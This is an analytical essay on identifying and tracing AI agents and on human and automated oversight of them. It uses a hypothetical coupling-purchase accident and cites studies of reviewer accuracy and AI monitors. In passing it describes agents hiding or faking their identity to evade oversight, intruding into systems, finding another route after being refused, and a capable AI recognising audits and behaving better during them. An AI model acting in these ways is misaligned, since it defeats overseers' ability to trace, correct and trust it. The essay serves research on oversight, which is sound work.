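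Accountability requires an explanation as well as compensation. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe an AIC that must keep a log and an owner who must fund it, but they mention no duty on the owner to explain what the log contains. If an AIC had sold the couplings, the injured operator might receive compensation and a copy of the log, but have no person she could require to tell her why it happened.

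## Whether identity and traceability should rank as primary safeguards

The main reason to treat identity and traceability as primary safeguards is that lawyers, insurers and anyone trying to revoke an agent's authority usually have to establish which agent acted, and often for whom. But "primary" can mean either that other safeguards will not work until this one exists, or that additional researchers or funding would do the most good here.

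The first meaning does not imply the second. A hospital can do little without electricity, but a medical charity would rarely spend its next donation on the power grid, because others already pay for it.

This could apply to agents as follows, using invented numbers. Suppose reliable identification would prevent 100 units of harm, including all the harm that lawsuits and insurance could prevent with its help, and has a 90% chance of becoming available without extra research. A team that raises the chance to 92% prevents an expected 2 units. If the same team could instead raise the chance of a safeguard that would prevent 30 units from 10% to 20%, it would prevent an expected 3 units and should work on that safeguard. But if identification had only a 50% chance of becoming available and the team could raise this to 60%, working on identification would prevent an expected 10 units and would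 be the better project.

The more safeguards depend on identity, the more it is worth having. People who agree on its value can still disagree about how much a research team can change the chances of identity being put in place.

### What each safeguard needs to know

| Safeguard | What someone has to know to use it |
|---|---|
| Suing for damages | Which person or company was behind the agent |
| Insurance | Whether a policyholder's agent caused the loss |
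| Revoking one agent's authority | Which agent it is, though not always whose |
| Measuring how much AI systems spend unsupervised | Whether an agent made each payment and whether a person approved it |
| Undoing an agent's actions | What the agent did |
| Human approval of risky actions | What the agent is about to do |
| Training agents to behave better | Nothing about who will use them |

Lawsuits, insurance, selective revocation and the measurements that disempowerment researchers want all require some form of identification, so identity is primary in the first sense for these uses.

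An agent's ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, but a company can benefit from some other safeguards even if hardly anyone else uses them. Chan and colleagues describe two of these in their 2025 paper on agent infrastructure. Oversight layers detect when an agent needs outside help and let someone reject its action or supply missing information. Rollbacks undo or void what an agent has done. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with few resources might start with tools that do not need wide adoption, but they take "no explicit stance on prioritization".

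An oversight layer that held substitute parts until the manager approved them might have prevented the injury at the conveyor company. It would have needed no identifiers or cooperation from the supplier, but the manager would still have had to check the load rating.

Identification itself depends on the security of digital keys and the computers that store them, because a stolen ID points to an innocent principal. Ordinary computer security should therefore probably rank above agent identity if safeguards are ranked by how many others rely on them.

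### What good behaviour does not guarantee

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers or users intend. Even if it succeeds, identification will still be needed, because alignment techniques do not assure the other party to a deal that any human will answer for it. Chan and colleagues give the example of a user who instructs an agent to do something illegal.

A fraudster might use an agent to order $5,000 of couplings on credit. If the agent is aligned with its user, it will help with the fraud, and the better it follows instructions, the greater the risk to the supplier. The supplier needs a way to find the person instructing the agent, which the agent's obedience cannot provide.

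Developers can train agents to refuse illegal requests, which makes identification less urgent for some harms but does not replace it. An agent that always refused such requests would protect the supplier from deliberate fraud, but it would not protect anyone from an honest misunderstanding about the word "equivalent". The supplier would also have no easy way to tell whether the agent placing the order was one that refused illegal requests.

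### Chan's backup plan

Alan Chan, the paper's lead author, works at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. On 23 April 2025, Chan presented the case for this work to alignment researchers in Singapore. The programme had more than 40 presentations (*Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025*, 2025), most of them about making models themselves safer or harder to attack.

Chan, in *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, called alignment necessary but did not expect it to be enough. Training may not carry over to situations developers could not predict, and competition may push companies to release agents before they are safe. Chan therefore wanted a "backup plan" that changes the agent's environment as well as the agent. For example, an agent has to contact a victim and arrange a transfer of money to scam them, so it can do no harm if everyone refuses to deal with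 it.

Chan's main example was agent IDs, because they leave an audit trail to whoever is responsible. Chan called enforcement an important open question. One possibility was for websites to adapt their existing anti-bot software to block every agent without a valid ID.

A few months earlier, in *Alan Chan on Agent Infrastructure*, the AI safety podcast host Filan had pressed Chan on how this compares with other approaches, using roads as an analogy. Clear markings help drivers who want to drive well, speed bumps slow everyone down, and number plates help the authorities find dangerous drivers afterwards. Chan thought the equivalent of clear markings, such as giving an agent the relevant laws before a transaction, works for agents inclined to obey them. But he thought identification works "even if your agents are bad", because other agents can refuse to deal with them.

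Chan was careful not to claim that infrastructure is more reliable than work on the agents themselves. The argument was for a "Swiss cheese" approach, in which several imperfect safeguards cover each other's holes. On what to prioritise within agent infrastructure, Chan admitted to being "pretty confused" and offered two rules of thumb:

- Look for easy wins. Many people already agree that users should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and the EU's AI Act has a provision to that effect. Chan added that an easy win might still not be a useful one.
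- Prefer tools that people can strengthen or relax as evidence comes in. An ID could begin as a bare number with no information about the user. If agents often got round their limits, the ID could also list the agent's tools and identify someone accountable for it. A switch that let one authority shut down any agent would be harder to give up once companies had built it in, and a government might misuse it.

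This is a good case for adding identification to existing safeguards, but it does not show that identification should come first. A new safeguard is most valuable when it fails for different reasons than the existing ones. Identification only partly meets this test. A flaw in an agent's training need not affect the registry that records its owner, but a company that skips safety tests to release its product sooner may also skip the identifiers, so competition could weaken both safeguards at once.

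At a workshop in July 2026, Chan asked researchers for ways to measure whether safety work is keeping pace as AI systems automate AI research, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). One concern was that oversight inside AI companies relies on people who notice sabotage or question bad decisions, and automation may remove those people. This suggests that even a leading advocate of agent IDs sees other urgent uses for researchers' time, though it does not mean that Chan has lost confidence in agent IDs.

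### Agents that would not identify themselves

A capable agent trying to evade oversight would avoid using its true identifier if it could, and might present someone else's or pass for a human. This is the most serious objection to ranking identity first, because such an agent could do far more damage than one that makes a careless purchase.

Chan's answer is that others can refuse to deal with an agent that doesn't identify itself. How well this works depends on how many alternatives the agent has. If 95 of 100 hosting companies demand identification, an agent that needs to rent a computer can still go to the other five. But if it needs to withdraw money from a particular bank, only that bank's checks matter. Refusal should therefore work best where there are few suppliers and the law can reach all of them, which supports the proposal by Hadfield and colleagues to be strictest about goods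 such as AI chips and biological materials.

Refusing to deal with unregistered agents also works only for actions that need somebody's agreement. OpenAI's agents did not ask Hugging Face for permission to enter its systems, so such a policy would not have kept them out. Stopping agents like these depends on monitoring by the company that runs them and on secure systems. The claim that identification works whatever an agent's motive is true of trade but much weaker for intrusion.

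### What companies will build anyway

Safety researchers can add less by working on identity tools if companies are going to build them for their own reasons. Chan also wrote the fullest analysis of this point, and it is somewhat more credible because it weakens the case for research that Chan has encouraged.

Chan argues in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* that private companies have strong incentives to supply most of this infrastructure. Customers want agents they can control, so developers will offer spending limits, permissions that users can withdraw, and ways to undo mistakes. Online platforms will also want identification from people as well as agents. A review site might require everyone who posts to show proof of a real-world identity, or at least of a social media account.

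The incentives are weaker for tools that manage risks to the whole economy, because few people choose an agent on that basis. Chan's examples include pooling anonymised data from many companies to spot large-scale failures, and "circuit breakers" that temporarily restrict agents in an emergency. The precedent from finance is discouraging, because the United States created a council to monitor risks across its financial system only after the 2008 crisis, and regulators standardised stock-market circuit breakers only after the 1987 crash.

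Chan also identifies ways privately built tools might fall short. A company that sells both agents and anti-bot software could quietly exempt its own agents. Identification systems might work on only one platform, much as a business cannot transfer its Google Maps profile to Yelp. In the couplings order, a separate system for each company could break the trail at every handover. Chan thinks governments should watch for such problems but sees no need yet for major intervention. The only task that clearly requires governments is giving agents a way to prove that an official ID is genuine.

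This analysis is persuasive about identification that helps the parties to a deal, but less reassuring about the injured operator. The companies involved in the order earn nothing by letting her lawyer reconstruct it, and several of them could be sued.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, describes this as a market failure. Companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and when they fall on third parties. Traceability may be especially vulnerable. A company has little reason to pay for better records if nobody can trace harms to it, and without those records, later harms will also be untraceable.

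Some of the missing pieces may also be too hard for companies to build soon. *AI Identity* concludes that more engineering alone will not close five gaps, and calls for foundational research. Two of the gaps are accountability when agents redelegate and verifying intent, which presumably means checking that an agent does what its principal meant. The conclusion seems too strong for redelegation, because engineers are already drafting standards that could solve part of the problem. It is more convincing for intent, since a better token format would not have revealed that two companies meant different things by "equivalent".

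Researchers who want to work on identity should therefore probably leave ordinary logins and payment permissions to industry. They could add more by working on records that span companies and remain available to outsiders, or on ways to count agents' decisions across an economy, since companies have little commercial reason to pay for either.

### Other uses of researchers' time

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, come closest to a ranking of research by how much good extra money would do. They listed 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security, and 53 specialists rated the ones they knew. For each area, respondents gave scores from 1 to 5 for two statements:

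1. Solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
2. An extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The researchers multiplied the average scores, so the maximum was 25. Four of the top five areas involved predicting or testing what AI models can do, such as helping with weapons or deceiving people. The other was overseeing and monitoring agents, which scored 19.7, not far below the top score of 21.25.

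The results also illustrate why the two meanings of "primary" differ. Respondents rated eight areas as highly important but not tractable with $10 million, including access control and confidential computing, which protects data while a computer processes it. Agent identity relies on this kind of security, but by these ratings a modest grant would not achieve much in either area.

The survey is only weak evidence against prioritising identity. Some of the highest average ratings came from three or four people. The researchers deliberately left out governance and social questions, so respondents could not rate the legal half of an accountability chain. The threshold for severe harm also excludes cases like the couplings, where one person is hurt, unless the same mistake happens on a huge scale. The survey is therefore poorly suited to someone worried about many small failures that nobody corrects.

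Researchers also have different skills. A specialist in neural networks may contribute little to a standard for delegation records, and an expert in company law may contribute even less to testing models for deception. Many of the people best placed to work on identity would probably otherwise work on other projects in security or law, so their work on identity may take little away from alignment research.

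### How expert reports place identity

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) grouped identity and accountability mechanisms for agents with tools for monitoring AI after its release in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*. These tools form one layer among several, alongside safer training and filters on what models produce. The researchers considered the mechanisms to be at an early stage and found it "too early to assess" whether they would be effective or practical at scale. Cost, compatibility with existing systems and resistance to tampering were unresolved.

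Three months later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it was uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, partly because so many parties share responsibility. The growing use of agents with less human oversight adds to the uncertainty. This supports the view that accountability is a real problem, but it does not establish that identifiers are the best solution.

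An international meeting of AI safety researchers, companies and officials in Singapore in May 2026 gave identity and traceability their most favourable placement, including traceable identity and auditable records among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Other principles include giving agents as few permissions as possible and being able to interrupt them. The list follows the stages of building and running an agent, so its order is not a ranking. The participants acknowledged that an organisation could satisfy all ten principles and still not rule out harm to people who had nothing to do with its agents.

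Participants in the meeting also found that developers had converged more on attribution than on any other kind of agent infrastructure. Tools for detecting and correcting harmful behaviour were less mature. This is encouraging for those who think other safeguards need identity first, but it is also a reason to fund other work next.

### Different fears and different forecasts

Some of the disagreement comes from what people fear, so people who agree on how well the tools perform could still rank them differently. Someone worried about careless companies will see traceability as close to essential, because such companies will mostly use the identifiers they are given and can fix the problems investigators find. Someone worried about fraud will value identification where counterparties insist on it. Someone who expects agents to resist control will want containment and monitoring first. Someone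 who fears that institutions will stop needing people may see identity mainly as a way to measure that problem.

Chan and colleagues consider communication protocols and commitment devices, which enforce agreements between agents, most important for addressing failures of cooperation. They consider oversight layers and rollbacks most useful against misuse or misaligned agents. Identity can help with both kinds of problem, so it could be a sensible investment for a funder who doesn't know which threat will matter most, even if it isn't the best choice for any single threat.

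Other disagreements are about the tools, and evidence could settle more of them. Optimists expect most important services to check identifiers, while sceptics expect them to skip the checks when a sale is at stake. Optimists also expect companies to keep records that outsiders can use. Researchers could test both forecasts by randomly sampling transactions that passed through several companies' agents, with those companies' consent, and trying to trace each one to a principal. Funding further research on tracing would be hard to justify if they succeeded nearly every time, but much easier to justify if the trail usually ended at the second company.

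## Whether a traceable chain gives people control

In a hypothetical country, tracing works perfectly. Every AI agent signs what it does, a complete, accurate log records each action with the authority behind it, and a court can identify the owner in seconds. However, the owners approve whatever their agents propose. The proposals usually turn out well, there are thousands of them, and an owner who went back to using human buyers would lose her customers to cheaper rivals within months.

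Over several years, purchasing agents in this country come to favour suppliers whose agents reply at once. Suppliers with human sales staff lose orders and close, which removes the people who used to ring a customer and ask whether she really wanted the lighter coupling. Accidents become a little more common. Investigators trace each one to an owner, the owner explains herself and pays compensation, and the agents keep buying as before.

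This fully traceable economy has attribution and a good deal of accountability but very little control, because nobody in it can change or stop what the agents do as a group.

### Four things the owners need

Suppose an owner reads a log of part numbers, prices and signatures. She can't tell from these that a coupling is too weak. She needs to understand what an action will do and why that might matter. An engineer might explain the problem to her on Friday, when the coupling has been in a machine since Tuesday. She therefore also needs time, or at least a warning early enough to act on.

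Suppose next that the warning comes before the purchase, but the software can't hold an order, or holding it would stop a production line that she can't afford to stop. She then needs the power to intervene. Finally, suppose she could hold the order cheaply, but the machine operators at risk work for her customers and are unlikely to sue her. She might not bother, so she also needs a reason to use that power.

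One person doesn't have to satisfy all four conditions. An engineer could have the understanding and a manager the power, as long as the engineer can reach the manager before the parts arrive. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) similarly requires systems that keep a person involved to let people both find unwanted behaviour and react to it effectively.

A traceable chain helps people understand an event, because they can't explain what they can't reconstruct. It also gives owners a reason to act, because an owner whom investigators can find may have to pay. It does little to give people time to act, since it records what has already happened, and it gives nobody any power. Even an owner who can switch off her own agent can't stop the drift away from suppliers with human staff, because the other owners' agents would continue it.

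### Seeing without being able to change anything

Critics of transparency emphasised this case before companies used AI agents. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, questioned the idea that people who can see a system therefore know how it works and can govern it. They set out ten limits of transparency as an ideal and sketched a form of algorithmic accountability that starts from those limits. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which itself scores AI developers on disclosure, cites Ananny and Crawford to support the point that organisations often keep their bad practices unless the public or a government presses them to change. Robodebt fits this description, since a department's own files contained legal advice against the scheme's method.

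Pressure has to come from somebody who reads the records critically. *Transparent to whom?*, a 2018 article, concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a "critical audience". The owners in the traceable economy are a poor audience because they gain from not looking. Trade unions, journalists or insurers' engineers might be better, if the law let them see the logs and they could understand them.

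Advocates of agent identity could fairly reply that they never claimed a record would change anything by itself. Hadfield and colleagues, for instance, want identifiers so that courts and regulators can act. A log that nobody reads this year may also become useful after a scandal. The criticism is therefore a reason not to treat traceability as sufficient, but it leaves open whether traceability is necessary.

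### When a human approver makes matters worse

Governments often respond to worries about control by requiring a person to oversee the software's decisions. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies still give flawed systems undeserved legitimacy, because an agency can point to its human reviewers instead of fixing the software or asking whether to use it at all. Agencies and vendors can also shift the blame to the reviewers, much as in Elish's account of the moral crumple zone.

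If Green is right, the owners' approvals in the traceable economy may be worse than no approvals at all. Each approval adds a signature to the log, which makes it look as though a person considered the order. Without the approvals, an investigator could at least tell from the log that nobody had looked.

Green would shift the burden from individual reviewers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would have a democratic say in whether to accept the justification. For example, a public body that wanted an agent to buy machine parts might first have to test whether its reviewers noticed couplings with too low a load rating. If they didn't, the body would have to add another safeguard or go without the agent.

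This has the advantage of coming before any order, when there is still time to think. It suits governments better than companies, though, because an agency can wait for a public review, while a firm that is losing customers will resist one. Few voters would want to spend time reviewing a firm's purchasing software, either. Green also accepts that it is still an open empirical question whether better forms of human oversight could work, so the argument depends partly on how well people review what agents do.

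### Answering for a decision somebody else made

The owners in the traceable economy do explain themselves after accidents, but the value of their explanations is open to doubt. Shabad (2026), in *The three-year test*, argues that only the author of a decision can answer for it, meaning a person who knew the circumstances, compared the options and was free to choose differently, and that anyone else can only describe what the system did. Shabad calls confidence in complete records the "audit trail illusion" and proposes testing companies on whether a senior leader could, without documents and under hostile questioning, reconstruct and defend the reasoning behind an important decision made three years earlier.

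The owners would fail this test, but so would many human executives whose decisions were sensible, because three years is a long time to remember anything. In Shabad's main example, the 2018 scandal at Danske Bank, the Danish regulator found that the bank's directors and executives could not answer a number of its questions. Shabad treats this as a lack of understanding, but also reports that the regulator found they couldn't answer because the bank had documented its decisions poorly. Better records might have helped them a good deal.

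The claim about authorship is too strong as well, since a minister can be accountable for an official's blunder without having made the decision.

Shabad is more persuasive about skill. When software takes over analytical work, experienced staff review its recommendations instead of doing their own analysis, and new recruits learn the tool without learning the work it replaced. The article gives no figures on how often this happens, but it describes a plausible way for a company to lose two of the four conditions together. Once the experienced staff retired, the conveyor company would have nobody who understood load ratings or could take over the purchasing if the directors wanted to switch the agent off.

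### Responding to human reasons

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), writing mainly about weapons, set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing. These conditions require more than a record but less than authorship.

Tracking means that a system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. It depends on how the system would behave if those reasons or facts were different. In one example, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies without a mistake, but it did so by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The supplier's sales agent had a similar fault. It treated couplings of the same size as equivalent, which fails when a customer needs one that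 can bear more weight.

Tracing requires much more than traceability. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the purpose is to have someone in the chain who is able and motivated to prevent the harm, as well as to find someone to blame afterwards.

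They describe a case in which the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders will use it carefully, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Every action has a known commander behind it, yet no one satisfies the tracing condition. The couplings order may have been similar. The software company's engineers could have known that their agent sent other agents only a part number and a budget, and the purchasing manager knew that she would have to answer for a bad order, but neither side had the other's knowledge.

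Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A drunk driver may be in no state to control the car, but she is responsible for a crash because she chose to drink when she knew she would be driving. Similarly, someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin is responsible for the result. So a manager who chose her agent carefully and understood its limits might have meaningful control even while she is asleep.

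On this account, the problem with the traceable economy is that the owners would keep approving everything even if their agents got worse, because they can't afford to stop. Approving everything is not wrong in itself. An airline passenger can reasonably give up control of the aircraft if she has looked at the airline's safety record and would choose another airline if that record got worse. The owners' current views on safety won't affect what the agents buy unless someone built the agents to respond to the safety of machine operators.

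Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons should count. They accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals, so an agent that faithfully serves a reckless owner would meet their standard. They also want people to be able to verify that a system responds to human reasons, which for agents usually means someone has to look at what the agent did.

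### Reading ten thousand actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take about 83 hours, so the company would need more than ten people checking full time, at eight hours a day. It could instead check a random sample. If five of the day's actions are bad and the company checks a share s of the total, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad action is about 1 − (1 − s)⁵.

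| Share checked | Time needed each day | Chance of including at least one of five bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 minutes | 5% |
| 10% | 8 hours | 41% |
| 45% | 38 hours | 95% |
| 100% | 83 hours | 100% |

A small sample will almost always miss a single disastrous order, but it does better against a mistake that keeps recurring. If the agents make five bad purchases every day for the same reason, a 1% sample has an even chance of including one within two weeks and a 95% chance within two months. The company can then fix the cause. Sampling could reveal that a purchasing agent repeatedly leaves out load ratings, though perhaps not before a coupling breaks.

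The table also assumes that a reviewer who sees a bad action will recognise it.

### How much reviewers catch

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers, who each decided whether to approve 12 actions proposed by an agent. Six of the actions broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files and the auditor is an approved recipient, so, as with the couplings order, only someone who knows the earlier steps can see what is wrong.

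The volunteers were split into four groups of 20, which saw different amounts of information:

| What the reviewer saw | Bad actions approved | Good actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
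| The same facts, with the action's overall effect stated and linked to earlier steps | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Records clearly helped, but reviewers with the entire history still approved about a third of the bad actions. If reviewers at the company with 10,000 actions a day missed the same share, their chance of catching a bad action by reviewing a 1% sample would fall from 5% to about 3%.

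Stating the overall effect seemed to help further, but the adjusted improvement over the plain log was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, both groups approved 7 of 30 bad actions. Those numbers are small, but long chains of delegation are likely to produce this kind of violation.

Reviewing may be harder in ordinary work than in the experiment. Half of the experiment's requests were bad, which gave participants good reason to stay alert, while a reviewer at the company above would see one bad action in 2,000. On the other hand, the participants were unpaid volunteers judging invented scenarios, and an engineer who knows about couplings and has her job at stake might do considerably better. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

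Experience in the relevant kind of work does not remove the problem, though. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, faulty in a way that made a check fail, or faulty in a way that passed the checks. Participants readily caught the faults that made a check fail, but they often missed the others while feeling highly confident. Some had tested the code in ways that could not have revealed the fault. Similarly, testing only whether a coupling fits would not reveal that it is too weak.

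In interviews before the experiment, one person told Dissanayake and colleagues that finding an invented citation had "snapped me out of it". The owners in the traceable economy are rarely jolted this way, because the proposals usually turn out well.

People also stop checking what agents do. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and computer files and found that weaknesses in users' review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request for approval was uninformative, with some cases counted under both. Some users had turned off the requests because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. Because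 these are reports of trouble, they don't show how often review succeeds.

Experienced users may still oversee their agents to some extent. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic data in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted their agents more often. That could be a sensible use of limited attention if people interrupt at the right moments.

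### Owners who take care because they will have to pay

A defender of traceability could accept all of this and reply that nobody needs to read the log. Most drivers behave better because their cars have number plates, even though hardly anyone writes the numbers down. In the traceable economy, investigators always find the owner, so by the earlier arithmetic on penalties, ordinary compensation gives any owner who can pay it enough reason to take worthwhile precautions. She can do so without understanding each order, for example by buying a better agent or refusing to deal with suppliers that don't state load ratings. Because her careless rivals also have to pay for their accidents, she can more easily afford to be careful.

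This reply is convincing for broken couplings. It also shows that the thought experiment is unrealistic in one respect, because an owner who kept paying for accidents would probably not let her agents carry on exactly as before.

But suppose an agent saves her €2 million a year and causes accidents that cost her €300,000. She will pay and keep the agent. That may even be the right decision if the money fully makes up for the injuries, but it doesn't give her or anyone else more control over the agents. Liability also requires a victim with a legal claim, and nobody can sue over the fact that suppliers no longer employ people who ask awkward questions. Even for accidents, the price may be wrong for some time, because methods for pricing agents' failures and attributing responsibility are still at an early stage, according to Bengio and colleagues.

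### Audits that concentrate on risk

Bengio and colleagues report that Singapore's framework for AI agents calls for human approval at significant points, and names four triggers for it: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that the user has set. Auditors could use the same triggers to decide where to look, instead of choosing at random.

Suppose a rule selects 300 of the day's 10,000 actions, including four of the five bad ones. Reading them takes two and a half hours. If reviewers miss a third of the bad actions they see, they will find between two and three a day. With a random sample of the same size, they would find about one every ten days.

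The gain depends on knowing what to select. Like the €9,000 order for unsafe parts, the couplings order was small, routine and within its limits, so it probably wouldn't have triggered a review for high stakes or unusual behaviour. A user who had asked to see every substitute part would have caught it, but to ask for that, she would have needed to suspect that substitutes were dangerous. It therefore makes sense to review a small random sample as well, which can help catch risks that nobody has thought of.

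Every order looked reasonable, so targeted audits would not have revealed the drift towards faster suppliers if each company had checked only its own orders. An auditor with access to many companies' records could have plotted the trend in an afternoon. Traceability makes that possible, which is a real benefit, but the auditor would still need someone with the power to act on the finding.

### AI reviewers and who checks them

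Software can read 10,000 actions a day without the boredom that affects human reviewers. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what an agent does, independently of the agent's own account. It traces which files came from which and compares each pending action with the user's instructions. It then labels the action "allowed", "violation" or, if the evidence is incomplete, "unknown".

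In tests without human reviewers, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions itself, the share of unsafe effects that went through fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, with a small loss of legitimate work.

A verdict of "unknown" could have prevented the injury at the conveyor company. The manager had required that parts meet the specification, but no message about the coupling mentioned its load rating. A monitor that looked for evidence of each required property would have found none for the load rating and held the order, much as a careful human buyer would have hesitated.

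At the company with 10,000 actions a day, a monitor this good would miss about one bad action every two days. If it also wrongly held 1% of the good ones, a person would have about 104 held actions to review each day, which would take her under an hour. But more than 95% of them would be harmless, so she might soon start releasing them out of habit. Even with the clearest display in the experiment, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the bad actions, so letting a person overrule the monitor could release many of the bad actions it caught. The participants didn't see the monitor's verdict, though, and an explicit warning might have made them more careful.

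Someone also has to check the AI reviewer. Bengio and colleagues warn that the leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, and that people may struggle to understand and verify that oversight. In the traceable economy, owners who approve whatever their agents propose would presumably accept whatever the AI reviewer concluded. A second AI reviewer could check the first, but it might make the same mistakes, particularly if both use the same language model as the purchasing agent and interpret "equivalent" the same way.

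This need not go on forever, because people can test an AI reviewer without reading all its verdicts. An auditor could slip 100 orders with known faults into the queue each month and count how many the reviewer stops. If it stops 89 in January and 70 in June, something has gone wrong, and the auditor can find that out in hours instead of weeks. But auditors can plant only faults they have thought of, and a capable AI system might recognise a test and behave better during it. The auditor should be independent, since an owner who profits from quick approvals has little reason to look for reviewers that are too lenient.

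People may still notice things that AI reviewers miss. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) tracked corrections in a laboratory team of a human and several AI agents. Across three experiments, the human caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors introduced by one group of agents. The other agents caught many of the errors, often by examining code and logs. The human added a check on whether the results made physical sense. The figures come from a record of corrections, so they may leave out errors that everyone missed.

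### Refusing an action before it happens

Some actions can be stopped without a human or AI reviewer. A supplier's ordering system could reject any order that doesn't state the required rating for a load-bearing part, before anything ships. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that oversight has to happen while an agent is running, because checking finished work does not reliably catch the agent's errors. An automatic check in the ordering system meets that requirement.

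Ordinary users may not be good at writing rules for agents. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who wrote rules in advance with people whom the agent asked for approval as it worked. In the first 94 participants analysed, written rules blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than asking did. Only 16 of those participants wrote rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but a later analysis with more people gave a similar result. Asking also gave limited protection, since participants approved 40% of the overreaching actions that the agent put to them.

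A refusal can also fail because the agent goes elsewhere. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way after someone denies them permission. If one supplier turns away a purchasing agent for not stating a load rating, the agent might buy from another supplier that doesn't ask for one.

In the traceable economy, an owner acting alone would gain little by adopting strict rules, because her production line would wait for parts while her rivals' lines kept running. A law requiring every supplier to reject such orders would give the owners together a power that none of them has alone, because no owner would lose business to a less careful rival. A legislature would first have to notice the pattern of accidents, and the logs would help if people outside the companies could read them. It is harder to think of a rule that would have saved the suppliers' human sales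 staff, because no single order contained anything that a service should have refused.
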